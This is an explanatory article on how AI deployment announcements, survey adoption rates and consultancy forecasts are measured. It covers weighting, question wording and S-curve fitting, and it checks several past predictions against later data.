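# Announced AI deployments, real use and diffusion forecasts

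## What diffusion forecasts measure and where announcements enter

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, workers and tasks over time. A diffusion forecast for artificial intelligence (AI) estimates how much of the economy will be using it at some later date, and economists and policy analysts use that estimate to project productivity, employment and risk. Some of the evidence comes from surveys, and some comes from announcements, in which a company, its supplier or a consultancy reports that a deployment has begun or soon will. Some deployments turn out smaller, later or shorter-lived than announced, and others turn out larger. Forecasters who use announcements therefore have to decide how far to correct them, and in which direction.

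### What "50,000 staff" can mean

The sentence "company X is deploying AI to 50,000 staff" fits at least six different situations. Free Press Journal's *TCS Partners With Anthropic To Deploy Claude AI Across Enterprise* (2026) reported an announcement of this kind in June by the Indian IT services company TCS. EconoTimes' *Tech Mahindra to Deploy Gemini Enterprise Across 50,000 Employees* reported another that December, by a competitor that had chosen Google's product and disclosed neither a rollout timetable nor financial terms.

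| Stage | What is true | Whom the 50,000 includes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | The company has agreed to buy the tool; possibly nobody has it yet | People who may get access |
| Pilot | A limited trial is running, and its end or extension is still open | People who may get access if the trial goes well |
| Licences issued | The company holds a paid seat (a licence for one user) for each person | People who could use the tool |
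| Some staff active | Some licence holders have used it at least once in a stated period, often a month | People who could use it, of whom some do |
| Routine use | Staff use it on real work, outside any trial; this is production use | People who do use it |
| Work reorganised | The company has changed who does what because of the tool | People whose jobs have changed |

The order is only typical. A company can skip the pilot, and staff often start using a tool before their employer has signed anything.

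One text can also mix several stages. Microsoft (2025) announced in December 2025 that four IT services companies, Cognizant, Infosys, TCS and Wipro, "will deploy" more than 50,000 licences each for Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. In the same announcement, Microsoft wrote that Wipro had already deployed its 50,000. It also described the four firms as "not merely adopting AI but redesigning their workflows", a claim that belongs in the last row of the table, although most of the licences had apparently not yet been deployed.

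Six months after that claim, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 100,000 licences each at Infosys, TCS and Wipro, so a reader who had heavily discounted it would have been wrong about the licences. The update omits Cognizant without explanation. The usage figures are harder to interpret because they don't all use the same measure. Monthly active use is over 91 percent at Infosys and over 95 percent at Wipro, while the TCS figure is the share of licence holders who use AI in their daily work, 86 percent. Only Wipro has a count of actions, 23 per user per week, which taken at face value is four or five per working day. That is real use, but it doesn't show that anyone's job has been reorganised.

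AI adoption looks more limited in legal filings than in press releases. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the annual reports of large listed US companies on a five-level scale, from no mention of AI to deep integration. They chose these reports because US law prohibits materially false statements in them. For 2025, they put 11 percent of firms at deep integration and 10 percent at use in production. Another 18 percent showed no adoption, and the remaining six in ten or so were exploring or piloting AI.

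Their "pilot" level can include firms that have moved beyond pilots, though. The payments company Fiserv received that rating despite reporting current use of AI in customer service and fraud prevention, while FedEx scored one level higher on a passage that partly describes tests. The higher level requires a firm to state expected financial results, so the 21 percent in the top two levels probably undercounts production use.

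### Adoption rate and intensity of use

An adoption rate is the share of a stated population that meets a stated test of use in a stated period. Intensity of use is how much those adopters use the tool, measured in days, hours, tasks or spending. Adoption can be high while intensity is low, and studies of AI at work have usually found this. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) cites a survey from November 2025 in which 41 percent of US workers used generative AI for work but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. In a separate survey of executives, the largest group (35 percent) reported that their own use was up to one hour a week.

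Newer figures are consistent with this. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reported on a Census Bureau household survey that asked workers about particular tasks. Of those who had used AI for at least one of the tasks, 24 percent had used it every day of the previous week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. That share reached half in only 40 percent of occupations, and for under 3 percent of job tasks.

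The gap between trying a technology and using it fully is older than AI. Griliches (1960) showed in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost no Iowa farmer planted a whole corn crop with hybrid seed on the first try. Farmers doubted that the seed was any good, so they tested it on a small part of their land. The share of farmers who had tried it was therefore well above the share of corn acres planted with it.

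Payment is a poor proxy for either quantity. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that a company can pay for subscriptions that staff rarely use, and can also use free tools that leave no payment to observe.

### Counting firms and counting workers

Suppose an economy has three firms, with 10, 90 and 900 workers, and only the largest uses AI. The firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm equally, is one in three, or 33 percent. The employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its workers, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 percent. If 200 people at the large firm use the tool, the share of workers using AI is 20 percent. All three numbers are correct. If only the ten-person firm used AI instead, the firm-weighted rate would still be 33 percent, but the employment-weighted rate would be 1 percent.

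The US economy is similarly lopsided. According to Allen, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 percent of all firms and have 56 percent of the workers. They are also the most likely to use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put their rate at 37 percent, when 17 to 20 percent of all firms used AI.

Weighting firms by employment can change the estimated rate of AI use even when the survey, questions and period are the same. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a single Census survey and found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The gap existed before chatbots. McElheran (2024), in *A.I. Adoption in America*, found that fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI in a 2018 survey, and Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* gives the employment-weighted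 figure from that study as 18 percent. McElheran used a strict measure, which she told MIT Sloan covered use in production and excluded invention and "aspiration". Weighting is one reason why US estimates for late 2025 ranged from 18 to 78 percent.

An announcement about 50,000 staff therefore adds only one firm to a count of millions, but it adds 50,000 workers to the employment-weighted count, including those who never open the tool. For that reason Allen treats the employment-weighted survey figure as an upper bound on access. It isn't a strict bound on use, since staff also bring in tools on their own. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent that reported using it in a business function.

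### Why forecasters need the number

Productivity estimates multiply the gain per user by the share of workers who use AI. If AI saves its users 5 percent of their working time, the saving across the workforce is 0.6 percent when based on the 12 percent of workers who used it daily in Allen's figures, and about 2 percent when based on the 41 percent who used it at all. The choice of adoption figure alone more than triples the result. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) accordingly lists how many firms and workers use AI, and what they use it for, among the questions researchers must answer first.

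The effect on jobs depends on how fast a technology is adopted as well as how widely. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy in which faster adoption brings the technology's gains sooner but also displaces workers closer together in time, so that with instant adoption they all need new work at once. In this model, if the gains are below a certain threshold, some slower pace is better than instant adoption.

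For risk, the figure measures exposure, meaning how many organisations a common fault or misuse could reach. Yu and colleagues draw here on the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who argue that gradual adoption is best when a new technology might cause a disaster, because people learn about the danger before every sector depends on it. But if analysts believe that half the economy already runs on AI when few organisations use it, they will be too reassured by the fact that nothing has gone wrong.

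### The S-curve and its inputs

Successful technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as they approach a final level. Plotted over time, this makes an S. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic function to the spread of hybrid seed in US states and districts, and forecasters still use the same form:

A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the adoption rate at time t. L is the ceiling, the level where the curve flattens out. The midpoint t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The slope k sets the speed. With time in years, adoption takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling if k = 1, and eight years if k = 0.5.

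All three varied in the corn data. Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10 percent of their corn acreage by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948. The ceiling was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt but only 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where hybrids often didn't pay. Griliches added that a ceiling can move when the seed or the market improves, which makes the ceiling hard to forecast for a technology that changes as fast as AI. While adoption is far below its ceiling, growth is almost exponential, so a low ceiling with an early midpoint fits the data about as well as a high ceiling with a late one. Forecasters then have to get the missing parameters from other sources, such as announcements and consultancy figures.

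*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) forecasts the exposure of US occupations to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves. For the San Francisco Bay Area, it sets k, the speed at which jobs become exposed, at 0.85, between two bounds. The lower bound, 0.25, comes from a curve fitted to surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. The upper bound, about 2.1, comes from a projection by the research firm Gartner that agents would be in 40 percent of enterprise applications by the end of 2026, up from under 5 percent a year earlier. So a prediction about software features helps set k. A curve fitted to job postings gave only 0.13.

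The midpoint has a similar origin. Gupta and Kumar support their choice of early 2024 with McKinsey's finding that 62 percent of enterprises were at least experimenting with agents by mid-2025. Experimenting belongs near the top of the table of stages. The same survey found that 23 percent were scaling agents, which is closer to what "deployment" ought to mean. If each figure is treated as a share of eventual adopters and the slope stays at 0.85, using 23 percent instead of 62 moves the midpoint two years later.

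Their forecast is very sensitive to such choices. Raising k from 0.40 to 1.20 increases the share of the occupations they studied that pass their threshold for moderate risk in the Bay Area by 2027 from 2.5 percent to 87.3 percent. Adoption itself changes much less, from about 69 to 89 percent by their formula. Most of the swing comes from the threshold, because many occupations are close to it and a moderate change in adoption moves them past it. Forecasts with this kind of cut-off need particular care with the adoption input.

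### Who has reason to overstate or understate

Some incentives behind the announcements are fairly plain, although they are inferred rather than measured. A large named customer helps a vendor sell more licences. The vendor also chooses which usage figures to publish. Microsoft gave a count of actions per user for Wipro but none for Infosys or TCS. The customer may be selling something too. Tech Mahindra calls its own rollout "Client Zero" and plans to use the experience in projects for paying clients, so its announcement also advertises its services. Vendors have less reason to understate deployments, although a customer that wants secrecy can keep a large one out of the news.

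Consultancies sell help with adoption, so they benefit both from high adoption figures and from findings that most companies are getting little from AI and need advice. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), contains both. Nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use in at least one business function, but only 37 percent saw any effect on earnings, about the same as a year before. McKinsey's commercial interest doesn't make either number wrong. The survey also found that the share of respondents who had expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who later reported that it had.

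Executives may feel pressure to show that they are using AI to become more efficient, which Allen suggests could raise the AI use reported in surveys of senior leaders. A few years ago, when companies were still worried about the security of the new tools, these surveys may have understated use. Allen does not say how large the effect is. Legal liability encourages caution in annual reports, so the same company can sound bolder in a press release than in its filings without lying in either.

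Allen cites early workplace surveys that found a good deal of AI use happening without management's knowledge or approval. He doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, given how much adoption executives now report. Employers' figures can also overstate use. Where an employer tracks logins, an employee who opens the tool once a month counts as an active user.

Press coverage tends to repeat the company's figure when a deployment is announced and then to over-represent retreats, meaning deployments that a company withdrew, narrowed or reversed. Reversals are more newsworthy than launches, and journalists rarely report that a company renewed its licences. A failure rate based on news stories about failures will therefore be too high. The safer method is to start with a list of announcements and follow each one to its outcome, including outcomes that weren't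 newsworthy.

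## Why surveys of AI adoption give such different rates

Forecasters who want to compare one company's rollout with the rest of the economy usually turn to a survey of AI adoption, but recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Surveys can report very different rates and all be right if they differ in who answered, what counted as use, what period they covered or how the researchers weighted the answers. Checking these differences helps a forecaster judge whether two estimates actually conflict.

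### Three US surveys from late 2025

In a Federal Reserve note, Allen compares three well-run surveys of the same economy, taken at nearly the same time. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) covers firms every two weeks, the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) covers individuals, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) covers executives.

| | BTOS | RPS | SBU |
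|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Someone at the firm | Individuals | Senior executives |
| Responses | About 20,000 per survey | 5,000 to 6,000 | 1,032 |
| What counts as use | AI in any business function | Generative AI for one's job | Any of seven kinds of AI technology at the firm |
| Period | Previous two weeks | None stated in the main question | Current use |
| Weighting | Every firm counts equally | Every worker counts equally | Firms count by number of workers |
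| Result | 18% | 41% | 78% |

The SBU's 78 percent is the share of workers whose employer used AI of some kind. The share falls to 54 percent if only large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) count.

The BTOS is by far the largest of the three. Its sample of about 1.2 million employers outside farming is split into six panels. The Census Bureau sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each firm receives it every twelve weeks for a year. Answering is voluntary, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*. Bonney and colleagues put the response rate at around 10 percent from November 2025 to February 2026, which still produced about 117,000 responses. If AI users are more or less willing than other firms to respond, the published rate is off by an unknown amount, and a large sample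 doesn't correct that error.

The three headline figures don't measure how much people use AI, but follow-up questions in the RPS do. The 12 percent daily rate given earlier comes from these questions, which also show that 35.2 percent of workers had used generative AI at least once in the previous week. Allen also cites a Gallup survey from mid-2025 in which 8 percent of workers used AI daily, and another from December 2025 that gives 33 percent, but as a share of generative AI users rather than of all workers. On that basis the RPS figure is 12 out of 41, or 29 percent, which roughly agrees with the December survey.

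### How much of the gap is weighting

Firm size is the usual explanation for the gap between 18 and 78 percent, since counting by workers gives more weight to the large firms that use AI most. The trade news site TechInformed wrote that the size distribution "helps reconcile" the two numbers. Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are the biggest cause, but the note has no employment-weighted BTOS figure to test this.

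Bonney and colleagues have since provided a weighted rate, the 32 percent given earlier. Weighting explains 14 of the 60 percentage points in the gap, a little under a quarter, so the other 46 must have some other cause.

Weighting by employment probably can't explain the rest of the gap between the BTOS and SBU rates. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the sectors that use AI most, the employment-weighted BTOS rate is only 60 to 70 percent. The SBU rate for the whole economy is higher than that.

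The SBU's data also support this. Its rate is 69.4 percent when every firm in the sample counts equally, so weighting adds only about 9 points. But large firms make up a far greater share of the sample than of firms in the economy, which raises the 69.4 percent too. The table gives Allen's size distributions and the most recent BTOS rates by firm size, which come from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The BTOS rates are averages over the six surveys up to 4 October 2026, and the rate for firms with 1 to 49 employees is a simple average of four smaller size classes.

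| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Share of BTOS responses | Share of SBU responses | BTOS adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 19.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 2.2% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

Suppose the BTOS had surveyed the SBU's mix of firms. Multiplying each adoption rate by the SBU's share of responses and adding up gives

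0.382 × 22.6 + 0.149 × 27.9 + 0.195 × 33.5 + 0.274 × 40.7 ≈ 30 percent.

The SBU found 69 percent with that mix almost a year earlier, when BTOS rates were lower. Firms of similar size were therefore more than twice as likely to count as AI users in the SBU as in the BTOS. Chance can't explain the gap either, since the margin of error on 1,032 responses is about three points under ideal sampling.

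No standard multiplier converts a firm-weighted rate into an employment-weighted one. Weighting by employment roughly tripled the rate in McElheran's 2018 data, but multiplied it by 1.8 in the BTOS and by 1.1 in the SBU. The factor depends on how much more large firms use AI than small ones do, and on how many large firms are already in the sample.

### What explains the rest

Published figures allow a rough breakdown of the 60 points. Each row of the table below changes something about the measure.

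| Measure, late 2025 | Rate | Added |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS: firm uses AI in a business function, firms count equally | 18% | |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | 14 |
| BTOS: employees use AI for work tasks, weighted by employment | 41% | 9 |
| SBU: firm uses LLMs, weighted by employment | 54% | 13 |
| SBU: firm uses any of seven technologies, weighted by employment | 78% | 24 |

The breakdown is approximate, because taking the steps in a different order would change their sizes somewhat, but it suggests that what counts as AI affects the adoption rate more than weighting does.

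The largest step, 24 points, comes from firms that use something on the SBU's list but not LLMs. The list includes robotics, autonomous vehicles, machine learning, image processing and visual content creation. The BTOS definition of AI is also broad and lists machine learning and machine vision, but not robots. An executive at a factory with robots and no chatbots would tick a box in the SBU, while a colleague could reasonably answer "no" in the BTOS.

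Wording also matters within a single questionnaire. In the months when the U.S. Census Bureau added extra AI questions to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), firms first reported whether they had used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. They later reported whether employees had used it in the last six months to assist with tasks such as writing emails and summarising documents. Some firms answered no about business functions but yes about employees' tasks. The longer period probably contributes to this difference, but the RPS suggests that its effect is modest, since counting only use in the previous week lowers the rate among workers from 41 to 35 percent.

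Lists and examples probably help people remember using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks. That is 14 points above the RPS rate four months earlier. The RPS rate had risen about 10 points over the previous year, so four months at that pace would add only about 3. Adoption may have sped up, but the list of tasks seems more likely to explain most of the difference. The Bureau's BTOS put the rate for firms at 19 percent that same month.

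The rates may also differ because some respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. In late 2025, 10 or 11 percent of BTOS respondents answered "do not know." If all of their firms used AI, the firm-weighted rate would rise from 18 to at most 29 percent. Respondents who wrongly answer "no" are harder to count, but a comparison with the RPS, a survey of workers, hints that there are some. In the BTOS, firms where employees use AI for tasks have 41 percent of the workforce, and in the RPS, 41 percent of workers use generative AI. Both figures could be exactly right only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did.

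The two populations don't fully match, because the BTOS leaves out government and people who work alone. Still, it seems that either BTOS respondents miss much of their colleagues' AI use or workers overstate their own. Allen's doubts about hidden use rest on reports from executives in the SBU, but the person who fills in a Census form may know less than they do.

Allen also suggests that BTOS respondents may still read the question as being about substantial use, because the Census Bureau originally designed it that way. This could explain part of the 13-point gap between the BTOS task question and the SBU's figure for LLMs. Pressure on executives to appear up to date could explain another part, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the international survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which includes the SBU's answers, about nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment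 or productivity at their firms over three years. Executives trying to impress would presumably have claimed more. But use is easier to claim than results, and these executives used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

The share of workers whose employer has at least some AI use is probably well above the BTOS's 32 percent, because 41 percent of workers say they use AI and few workplaces have only users. The SBU's 54 percent for LLMs seems more plausible for access to chatbots and similar tools. The 78 percent is a reasonable estimate of something much broader, so it is unsuitable for forecasts of generative AI.

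### Two changes to the Census question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag reports that the national rate was 10 percent in September. It was 17.3 percent in the first survey with the new wording.

The Bureau had good reasons for the change. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services at all. Others first answered "no" but, after talking further with an interviewer, turned out to use AI for hiring, accounting or research. Ramp, a corporate card company, had long argued that the official figure was too low, and it publishes a competing index based on its customers' spending. Ramp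 also reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it meant starting the series again.

The change in question wording has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose someone joins the two series and fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. The rise from 10 percent in September 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 implies a slope k of about 1.0 per year, at which adoption would take four years to go from 12 to 88 percent. Using only answers to the new question, which start at 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025, gives a slope of about 0.5 and a forecast of eight years.

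Multiplying the old figures by a constant doesn't fix this. Allen finds that the reported rate rose by 47 percent in professional services, from roughly 23 to 33 percent, but by 159 percent in manufacturing, from roughly 5 to 12 percent. A national factor of 1.7 would be too high for professional services and too low for manufacturing, and there is no reason to think the right factor was the same in 2023 as in 2025. Linking the old and new figures properly would require asking some firms the old question and similar firms the new one during the same period.

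The second change came with the survey that the Bureau began collecting on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, the question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gives the full text, in which the examples have also changed from technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to uses, such as marketing, coding, customer service and pricing. The unfamiliar name could lead some firms to answer "no", while the more concrete examples could remind others that they do use AI.

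Results from two surveys with the new wording were available by late November. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of Census data by a healthcare AI consultancy, gives a national rate of 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent. The initial dip may mean nothing, because consecutive surveys go to different panels. A better comparison is between each result and the one twelve weeks earlier, when the same panel was due to answer. That difference was between 1.8 and 3.2 points in the last six surveys before the change, and 2.4 and 2.6 points in the two since.

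The new wording has had no visible effect on the national rate so far, though it could have affected particular groups. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent when the wording changed, but it had jumped to 27.6 from 24.8 percent two weeks earlier, and Goldschlag puts the standard error for sectors at 1 to 3 points. Kent Applied breaks its chart at the change, which is the right policy until there are more data.

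### The latest rates by firm size

Under the survey wording used from November 2025 to early October 2026, Willison's six-survey averages put AI use at firms with 250 or more employees at around 30 percent in February, rising later to 40.7 percent. Among small firms, use varies little with size: 23.3 percent for firms with 1 to 4 employees, 21.1 percent for 5 to 9, 22.1 percent for 10 to 19, and 23.8 percent for 20 to 49. The smallest firms have caught up since May, when the Census Bureau put their rate below 20 percent and found no significant change since December among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

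These averages lag a little when use is rising. The corresponding national average is 23.3 percent, compared with 24.6 percent in the last single survey, so a size class's average is best compared with the 23.3 percent figure. The national figure also mostly reflects very small businesses, because about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees.

A short movement in one size class can easily mislead. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo published a chart of the same data, with a heading stating that AI adoption was trending down for large companies. The rate for firms with 250 or more employees had slipped from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. The survey question changed two months later, so we can't tell whether the decline would have continued under the old question, but the rate under the new one has risen steadily.

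### McKinsey's survey and the British one

Tinkoff and colleagues report that 89 percent of organisations use AI, based on 1,719 online responses that McKinsey collected from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. The BTOS rate was about 20 percent in the same weeks.

The surveyed populations hardly overlap. Thirty-six percent of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all businesses. Of the 1,490 respondents whose rank appears in the results on personal AI use, 654 were top executives. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. This stops countries with many respondents from dominating, but it doesn't correct for company size, so the result is neither a firm-weighted nor an employment-weighted rate. McKinsey gives no response rate in its description of its method.

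A large organisation counts as using AI if one team in one function uses it. Of the organisations that use AI, 44 percent have begun to scale it across the enterprise, and the rest are still experimenting or running pilots. Since 89 percent of respondents' organisations use AI, about 39 percent of the total have begun to scale it. This is the better figure for deployment beyond trials, though it still describes McKinsey's respondents rather than businesses in general. McKinsey has also changed its definition of use several times since 2017, so its long-run chart mixes different definitions, as a joined BTOS series would.

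The UK government's study is closer in design to the BTOS. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses, conducted between 7 January and 21 April 2026, and 50 longer follow-up conversations. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that 32 percent of businesses used AI, up from 16 percent a year earlier, and that the rate in real estate was 45 percent.

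The BTOS rate during those months was between 17.5 and 19.8 percent. The higher UK rate does not necessarily mean that British firms are well ahead of American ones. People may answer differently on the telephone than on a form they complete alone, and in the Census Bureau's own interviews, some respondents changed their answer from "no" to "yes" after discussion. Yotzov and colleagues provide a sounder basis for comparing countries because they put the same questions to executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The doubling within the UK is more informative than the gap with the US, because it comes from two rounds of the same research programme and is far larger than the sampling error of about two points on the 2026 figure.

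### A checklist for any adoption percentage

1. **Who answered, and about whom?** A worker can describe their own use. An executive or an office manager is describing other people's.
2. **What exactly was the question?** Look for the list of technologies or tasks, and check whether a single user is enough for a "yes".
3. **What period does it cover?** "In the last two weeks", "in the last six months" and "regularly" are different tests.
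4. **What is the percentage a percentage of?** It may be all firms, all workers, workers at adopting firms, or only people who already use AI.
5. **How did the researchers weight the answers?** If they counted every response equally, compare the sample's mix of firm sizes with the economy's.
6. **How many people answered, and what share of those invited?** The number of responses determines the sampling error. The response rate shows how much room there is for a skewed sample.
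7. **Did the wording change between the dates being compared?** If it did, measure growth only within one wording.

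## How consultancy and analyst forecasts of AI adoption turned out

Several well-known claims about AI adoption are now old enough to check, but most lack at least one of the things a fair check needs: exact wording, a stated population and a deadline. Of eight prominent claims made between 2018 and 2026, only one has come true as worded. It was a forecast of project failures, and the firm that made it also counted the failures.

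### McKinsey's series from 2017 to 2025

McKinsey's annual survey reports current AI use, but forecasters such as Gupta and Kumar fit curves to it, so its quirks affect their results. The share of respondents whose organisations use AI rose from 20 percent in 2017 to 88 percent in 2025, but McKinsey changed its definition of use three times over that period (McKinsey, 2025).

| Year | What counted as use | Share of respondents |
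|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI in a core part of the business, or at scale | 20% |
| 2018, 2019 | At least one AI capability embedded in processes or products | 47%, 58% |
| 2020 to 2023 | AI adopted in at least one business function | 50%, 56%, 50%, 55% |
| 2024 (two surveys) | The same | 72%, 78% |
| 2025 | Regular use of AI in at least one function | 88% |

The biggest jump, 27 points in a year, came with the first change in the definition of adoption. A company with a single AI feature in one product would have counted as an adopter in 2018 but not in 2017. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) nevertheless opened its review of the period by reporting that adoption had more than doubled since 2017, and gave the definitions only in a footnote. The drop from 58 to 50 percent also coincided with a change in the survey. According to a footnote in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020*, the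 2019 survey had asked about adoption differently, so the drop is not evidence that companies were giving up on AI.

The longest run of figures under one definition is from 2020 to 2024. Over that period, the adoption rate rose from 50 to 56 percent and fell back to 50, although companies rarely abandon AI in every function at once. With about 1,500 responses, as in 2022, sampling error is two or three points, and the mix of companies that respond can also shift. A difference of five or six points between two of these surveys is therefore little reason to change a forecast much.

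In December 2022, Michael Chui, a partner at McKinsey, wrote of these numbers that "we appear to have reached a plateau". That was a fair description of the previous four years, but 50 to 60 percent was the limit only for an older set of tools. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November, and adoption under the same definition reached 78 percent in 2024. The share of respondents who reported using generative AI rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025.

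The Census Bureau's figures for the early years are much lower. McElheran's rate of under 6 percent of firms, or 18 percent when weighted by employment, comes from the Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey, which asked about use in 2017. McKinsey's figure for 2017, under its strictest definition, was 20 percent. This is close to the employment-weighted Census rate partly by luck, because the two surveys sample and weight so differently. But the match suggests that the looser definition accounts for much of the rise in McKinsey's rate to 47 percent a year later. A single Census figure can check the level of McKinsey's series but not its growth.

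The series was also at 89 percent in 2026, close to the maximum of 100, so forecasters can't learn much more from it about how AI is spreading.

### Plans for enterprise-wide deployment

In late 2018, the consultancy PwC surveyed about 1,000 executives at US companies that were investigating or implementing AI. Its *The six priority areas to unlock AI value in 2019* reported that 20 percent planned to roll AI out across the business during 2019. A year later, PwC's *Predicting AI's business priorities in 2020* reported that 4 percent planned an enterprise-wide rollout in 2020. PwC attributed the drop to leaders finding deployment harder than they had expected.

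The drop would have been similar if many of the plans had succeeded, so it doesn't show that 80 percent of them failed. EMARKETER's *How Far Along Are US Executives in Deploying AI?* (2018) gives the question from the first survey, which told respondents to select one answer. The second survey also allowed one answer, from five options. A company that had carried out its plan in 2019 would no longer be planning to deploy. It would probably have chosen "already implemented in multiple areas", as 18 percent did, because there was no option for companies that had already deployed AI everywhere.

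Still, it's unlikely that a fifth of these companies finished an enterprise-wide rollout in 2019. A Gartner survey that also covers AI spending in 2025 found that only 22 percent of organisations had scaled AI across multiple business units or taken an "AI-first" approach. Scaling across several units is easier than deploying everywhere, and companies had had at least six more years to do it. Unlike Gartner, PwC left out companies with no interest in AI, but that makes the 2018 plans look only slightly more realistic. PwC could find out by asking its original respondents what happened.

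The 20 percent is a share of companies that were at least investigating AI. If half of US companies were doing so in 2018, it would equal 10 percent of all US companies.

### Deloitte's three to six months

For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025, all directly involved in their companies' AI initiatives. A quarter estimated that at least 40 percent of their AI experiments had moved into production, and 54 percent expected to reach that level within three to six months. For those expectations to be met, the share of companies at that level would have to more than double by March 2026 at the latest. Deloitte wrote that this showed that the pathway to value was "clear and achievable", but the 54 percent figure only measures what respondents expected.

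No later survey seems to have repeated the question, but three related figures suggest that the companies fell short:

- Gartner's 22 percent of organisations that had scaled AI across business units is far below 54.
- In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about 39 percent of respondents' organisations had begun to scale AI.
- Sellers (2026), in *AI Agent Statistics*, reported in September that 71 percent of respondents saw fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production.

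The last figure means that at most 29 percent of respondents had half or more of their agents in long-term production. Deloitte's threshold was a little lower, at 40 percent of experiments, and agents are probably harder to deploy than the average AI experiment, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Deloitte's respondents. None of the three figures is decisive, but they all support the same conclusion.

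Deloitte itself gave a reason for doubt. It noted that pilots run on clean data with a small team, while production needs security reviews, integration and maintenance, and that a use case planned for three months can take 18 months. At that pace, an experiment that executives expected to finish by the end of 2025 would reach production in early 2027.

The share of experiments in production is also a flawed measure, because it can stay flat while production use grows. A company with ten experiments, three of them in production, is at 30 percent. If it starts ten more and moves another three into production, it has doubled its production use but is still at 30 percent. A company can also raise its share by ending weak pilots without deploying anything new. A proper test would ask the same companies the same question again, and ask for the number of deployments as well as the share.

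### Gartner's abandoned and cancelled projects

In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after proof of concept (a small trial to see whether an idea works) by the end of 2025. Gartner's later article *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* puts the share at 50 percent or more "by the end of last year". The article is undated, but "last year" most likely means 2025. By that figure, the forecast was correct, but anyone who used 30 percent as a best estimate expected too few projects to be abandoned.

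There are reasons to treat this verdict with caution. Gartner cites an analysis of "hundreds" of implementations but doesn't say how it selected them or what counted as a project. It also sells advice on avoiding such failures and promotes it in the article. The four causes it gives for the 50 percent, including poor data quality and unclear business value, repeat the 2024 forecast word for word. The forecast may have been right about the causes too, or Gartner may simply have reused its earlier explanation.

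Surveys of firms can't confirm the number in Gartner's forecast. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reported in November that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. If every firm ran ten projects and each had only a 7 percent chance of being abandoned for this reason, 52 percent of firms (1 − 0.93¹⁰) would have abandoned at least one. Checking the forecast would require a list of projects that had reached proof of concept by a certain date and a record of what happened to each.

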